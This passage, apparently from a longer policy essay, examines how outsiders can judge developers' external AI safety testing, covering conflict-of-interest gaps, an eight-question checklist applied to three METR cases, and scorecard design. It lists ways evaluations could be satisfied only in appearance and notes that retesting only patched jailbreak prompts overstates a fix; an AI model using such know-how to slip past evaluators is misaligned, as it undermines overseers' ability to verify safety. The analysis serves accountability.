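A test result can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment. A developer that cites a months-old test should therefore say what has changed in the model and its safeguards since then.

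### Gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

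One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR had not hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman found them in its own disclosures. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest tester would probably read as covering a job offer. Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist still seems right, because a hurried or less honest tester could answer every specific question correctly and leave out the most important conflict. Adding a question about jobs, consulting and job offers over the past four years would cover most of what the checklist misses.

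AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the tester but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment. Public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report that OpenAI itself considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

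Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), criticises the Forum's members for drawing on the same donors and often hiring people from the AI industry. That criticism is a fair reason to look at who funds and staffs a tester, but it does not show that any particular finding is wrong. An outsider who finds a serious conflict of interest should look for a second tester without that conflict before relying on the result.

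### Eight questions for the public documents

The standards mostly describe what a good test should be like. An outsider has the narrower task of working out how the developer behaved, using a system card, a tester's report and perhaps a contract excerpt. The eight questions below draw on the standards and on the cases described earlier.

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | How a developer could satisfy it in appearance only |
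|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the request and the answer both on record? | The tester publishes a dated list of requests and replies | A list of the access the tester received | Publicise many small concessions and leave out one major refusal |
| 2. Who set the scope? | The tester publishes the questions it proposed next to those in the agreement | A statement that both sides agreed on the scope | Let the tester choose its methods, but only for questions that avoid the main risk |
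| 3. What did the developer refuse, and why? | A reason for each refusal, specific enough for an expert to dispute | A general reference to security or intellectual property | Treat an unwelcome subject as out of scope, so that it never counts as a refusal |
| 4. Was the tested model the one in use? | Exact versions, plus a list of later changes | A statement that the tester had a "near-final" version | Use the same product name for two different versions |
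| 5. Was there enough time before release? | Dates for the start of access, the final results and the release | The total number of days | Start early with an old version and supply the final one on the last day |
| 6. Who controlled the text? | A published contract clause that rules out a veto and lets the tester disclose redactions | A statement that the tester was independent | Leave the conclusions alone but remove the evidence for them |
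| 7. Did anyone retest after a change? | The original tester runs new tests and publishes the results | The developer reports that it fixed the problem | Repeat only the cases that the developer has already repaired |
| 8. Did any decision change? | A dated decision that the developer links to a specific finding | A statement that the findings "informed" the decision | Credit the tester with a change that the developer had already planned |

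The question about requests comes first because a good answer to it helps answer the others. A tester that lists everything it asked for will normally mention the model version, the dates and the subjects it wanted to examine. The best record has separate accounts from the developer and the tester, as in the gpt-oss review. The two counted the accepted recommendations differently, so readers could see exactly what was in dispute.

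Outsiders need to know what each organisation contributed to a test before they can judge who set its scope. Adan and colleagues distinguish between setting an evaluation's rules and contributing material under rules set by others. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, researchers from Kenya's AI safety institute designed tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that the Kenyan institute ran any of the models. The Kenyan staff deserved their credit as co-authors, but a reader who saw only the list of participants might think every institute had equal control. A developer's list of "external partners" can mislead in the same way.

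The time before release also has to cover repairs and retesting. If a tester needs 20 business days, the developer needs five to repair a fault and the tester needs five more to check the repair, the developer has to provide the model 30 business days, or six weeks, before launch. If the developer allows only 20 days, there is no time left to fix a fault before launch.

A retest can look successful even when the fix has done little. Suppose a tester finds 20 prompts that get past a safeguard, and the developer blocks each of them. If the tester repeats those 20, none will work, and the developer can report a 100% improvement. But if the tester writes 20 new prompts of the same kind and 12 succeed, the safeguard still fails on 60% of them. Readers should therefore check whether the retest used new prompts.

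Question 8 is hard to apply when a test finds no danger, because such a result shouldn't normally change a release decision. If the developer goes ahead as planned, outsiders cannot tell whether it listened to the tester or would have ignored bad news too. They can learn more if the developer announced beforehand which results would delay the launch. For example, if a developer wrote "we will not release this model if testers complete more than 10 of the 40 tasks" and then released it after a score of 6, others could check the decision against that rule. This is one reason OpenAI's refusal to publish its danger thresholds for gpt-oss matters.

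Outsiders also need to know how far a result applies beyond the test. ISED advises evaluators to describe test conditions in enough detail for readers to judge this. The eight questions concern a developer's conduct, so a developer could have good answers to all of them even if the test measured the wrong thing.

### The questions applied to three cases

"Not public" is a valid entry in this table. It can mean that the developer withheld the information, that the tester chose not to publish it, or that nothing has happened yet.

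| Question | gpt-oss review (2025) | Hugging Face investigation (2026) | Anthropic's agreement with METR (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request and answer on record? | Partly. OpenAI's answers to the six most urgent recommendations are public | Mostly. METR published a dated account of its main requests | Not public. METR has promised an account of its access |
| 2. Who set the scope? | OpenAI | OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions | Anthropic chose what to exclude. How METR sets its priorities is not public |
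| 3. Refusals and reasons? | OpenAI gave reasons for three refusals in public and others in private | METR could not run the main model, for a stated security reason. No public reason for barring direct access to infrastructure data | Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Any other refusals are not public |
| 4. Model in use? | Partly. METR saw a trial on o4-mini, and OpenAI then tested a retrained copy of the larger gpt-oss model | Yes, but METR had only records of the main model's actions | Not public |
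| 5. Time before release? | Yes, but OpenAI considered only changes feasible within 14 business days | Does not apply, since METR was investigating a past event | Not public whether a release would wait for METR |
| 6. Control of the text? | METR wrote its account, and OpenAI had it remove one comparison | METR wrote it, and OpenAI could remove non-public information | METR, with narrow categories for redaction and a right to object publicly |
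| 7. Retest after a change? | OpenAI reran its own tests, and METR checked the changes in the paper | METR rechecked the improved data, but nobody outside retested OpenAI's repairs in public | Not public |
| 8. Decision changed? | OpenAI changed the experiments. No public evidence that it changed the release decision | OpenAI allowed more visits and data. Any effect on later decisions is not public | Not public |

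The Hugging Face investigation has the best record of requests and answers, and the gpt-oss review has the clearest list of changes to a developer's work. Anthropic's agreement gives METR the strongest rights over its own text. The agreement's column also has the most gaps, which is unsurprising because the arrangement has only recently begun, while the other two columns describe finished work. METR's first report should fill several of these gaps. If they remain after that report, outsiders will have more reason to suspect that Anthropic or METR does not want to fill them.

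All three cases are weakest on the last two questions. There is no public evidence in any of them that an outsider retested a repair or that METR's findings changed a release decision. The two companies may have made such changes privately. But these are among the best-documented cases of outside scrutiny, so an ordinary system card with one sentence about external testers probably provides much less evidence.

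Counting good answers would be misleading because the cases had different purposes. In different cases, METR reviewed an experiment, investigated an attack and joined a company's risk assessment. The table is more useful for comparing the same developer over time, or two developers preparing similar models for release.

### Turning a company's sentence into a claim that others can check

OpenAI writes in its account of external testing that since GPT-4 "we've supported independent evaluations on early model checkpoints prior to deployment". This appears to be true, and METR's 2023 work on early versions of GPT-4 is an example. But it would also be true if OpenAI had given a tester an early, weaker version of a model for one day, made none of the changes the tester asked for and ignored the tester's warning.

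A developer could write this instead, with invented details:

> An outside organisation tested the model from 2 to 27 March. It asked for eight changes to the test. We made six, and its report lists all eight with our reasons for refusing the other two. We could remove trade secrets from that report but not its conclusions. The testers found one serious fault. We repaired it, and they ran new tests on the repaired version from 13 to 17 April. We released that version on 27 April, a week later than planned because of the fault.

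The new version answers seven of the eight questions. It doesn't say who set the scope, but one more sentence could cover that. The tester could publicly contradict several of its statements if they were false, such as the number of refusals and the date of the retest. None of these details would help a competitor build the model or an attacker misuse it. A developer that had treated its testers well would have little reason to prefer the vaguer sentence.

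Promises about future tests should be specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. Anthropic's safety policy provides for tests by outsiders "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same words, as Charnock and colleagues point out. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A company that promises outside testing only when it considers testing appropriate can hardly break its promise. Companies need some flexibility, since a qualified tester may be unavailable, but they could promise to give at least one outside tester 20 business days for testing before every major release, or to publish the reason if this proves impossible. Outsiders could then see when a company had made an exception.

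"Deep access," which Goodfire uses to describe its work at OpenAI, is another phrase that outsiders cannot check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the lack of a definition. Even a precise description of access would not show that the tester had learned anything, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates.

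### What documents cannot show

Documents rarely reveal requests a tester never made, or sentences it softened before anyone asked. They also do not show what the developer would have done without the tester. If a company delays a launch by two weeks after a bad result, it may have acted on the warning, or the product may not have been ready anyway. Minutes of the meeting where it decided on the delay might settle this, but companies seldom publish them.

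Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even auditors with extensive access to a company cannot yet rule out significant deception by it, so someone who reads only published reports can't either. An outsider can only look for contradictions between the developer's account and the tester's. Consistent accounts are reassuring, but both may rest on the same incomplete records.

The testers may not fully understand the evidence either, especially if they leave much of the reading to AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did. A report can accurately state that the testers had more than a thousand transcripts without showing how well any person or AI understood them.

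Outsiders also can't tell from a developer's record of good conduct whether a test predicts what the model will do in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Even if a developer granted every request, published everything and delayed its launch, the testers could still miss a danger that appears only when millions of people use the model.

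These limits may become more serious as models improve. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, testers and governments might soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo had an interest in saying so, since it wanted such access and later received some from OpenAI. But if Apollo is right, publishing better reports on outside tests will not be enough, because the tests will no longer support the conclusions drawn from them.

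### Whether public scorecards help

Few people will read a system card, a tester's report and a contract for every new model. Public scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's index save them some of that reading.

A scorecard has two advantages over individual test reports. It can compare companies openly, which METR tried not to encourage in its report on four developers. Its publisher can also ask every company the same question, which makes a refusal to answer more noticeable when competitors have answered. The Future of Life Institute, for example, asked each company who tested its models.

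An overall grade is a much weaker measure of how a developer responds to testers, because a company with strong security and poor relations with testers could receive the same grade as one with the opposite record. The ranking can also depend on how the scorers treat missing information. Suppose they award up to two points for each of the eight questions above. One developer publishes enough to answer four questions and gets 7 of the 8 possible points on those. Another publishes enough to answer all eight and gets 11 of 16. The first ranks higher if the scorers leave out unanswered questions (88% to 69%), but the second ranks higher if they count unanswered questions as zero (11 points to 7).

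| How the scorers treat "not public" | Developer that answers four questions | Developer that answers all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave those questions out | 88% | 69% |
| Give those questions no points | 44% | 69% |

The secretive developer wins easily under the first rule but loses under the second, which gives no points for missing information. The second rule at least rewards publication, but it treats an honest developer with a good security reason for withholding information the same as one that is hiding a bad answer. It would also give a low score to a new arrangement such as METR's at Anthropic before METR has had time to report.

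Companies have a reason to improve whatever a scorecard measures, whether or not safety improves. If the scorers count outside testers, a developer can get a better grade by giving five organisations two days each than by giving one organisation ten days, though the longer test might find more. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A scorecard could do the same if it measured mostly paperwork and companies used good grades to argue against regulation.

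A more useful scorecard would publish the answer to each question with a link to the evidence, and separately report how many answers are not public. Scorers could then ask the tester to confirm the developer's answers, where the contract allows it. Journalists would probably give such a table less attention than a letter grade, which is a disadvantage because bad publicity is one of the few penalties a company faces for refusing to answer.
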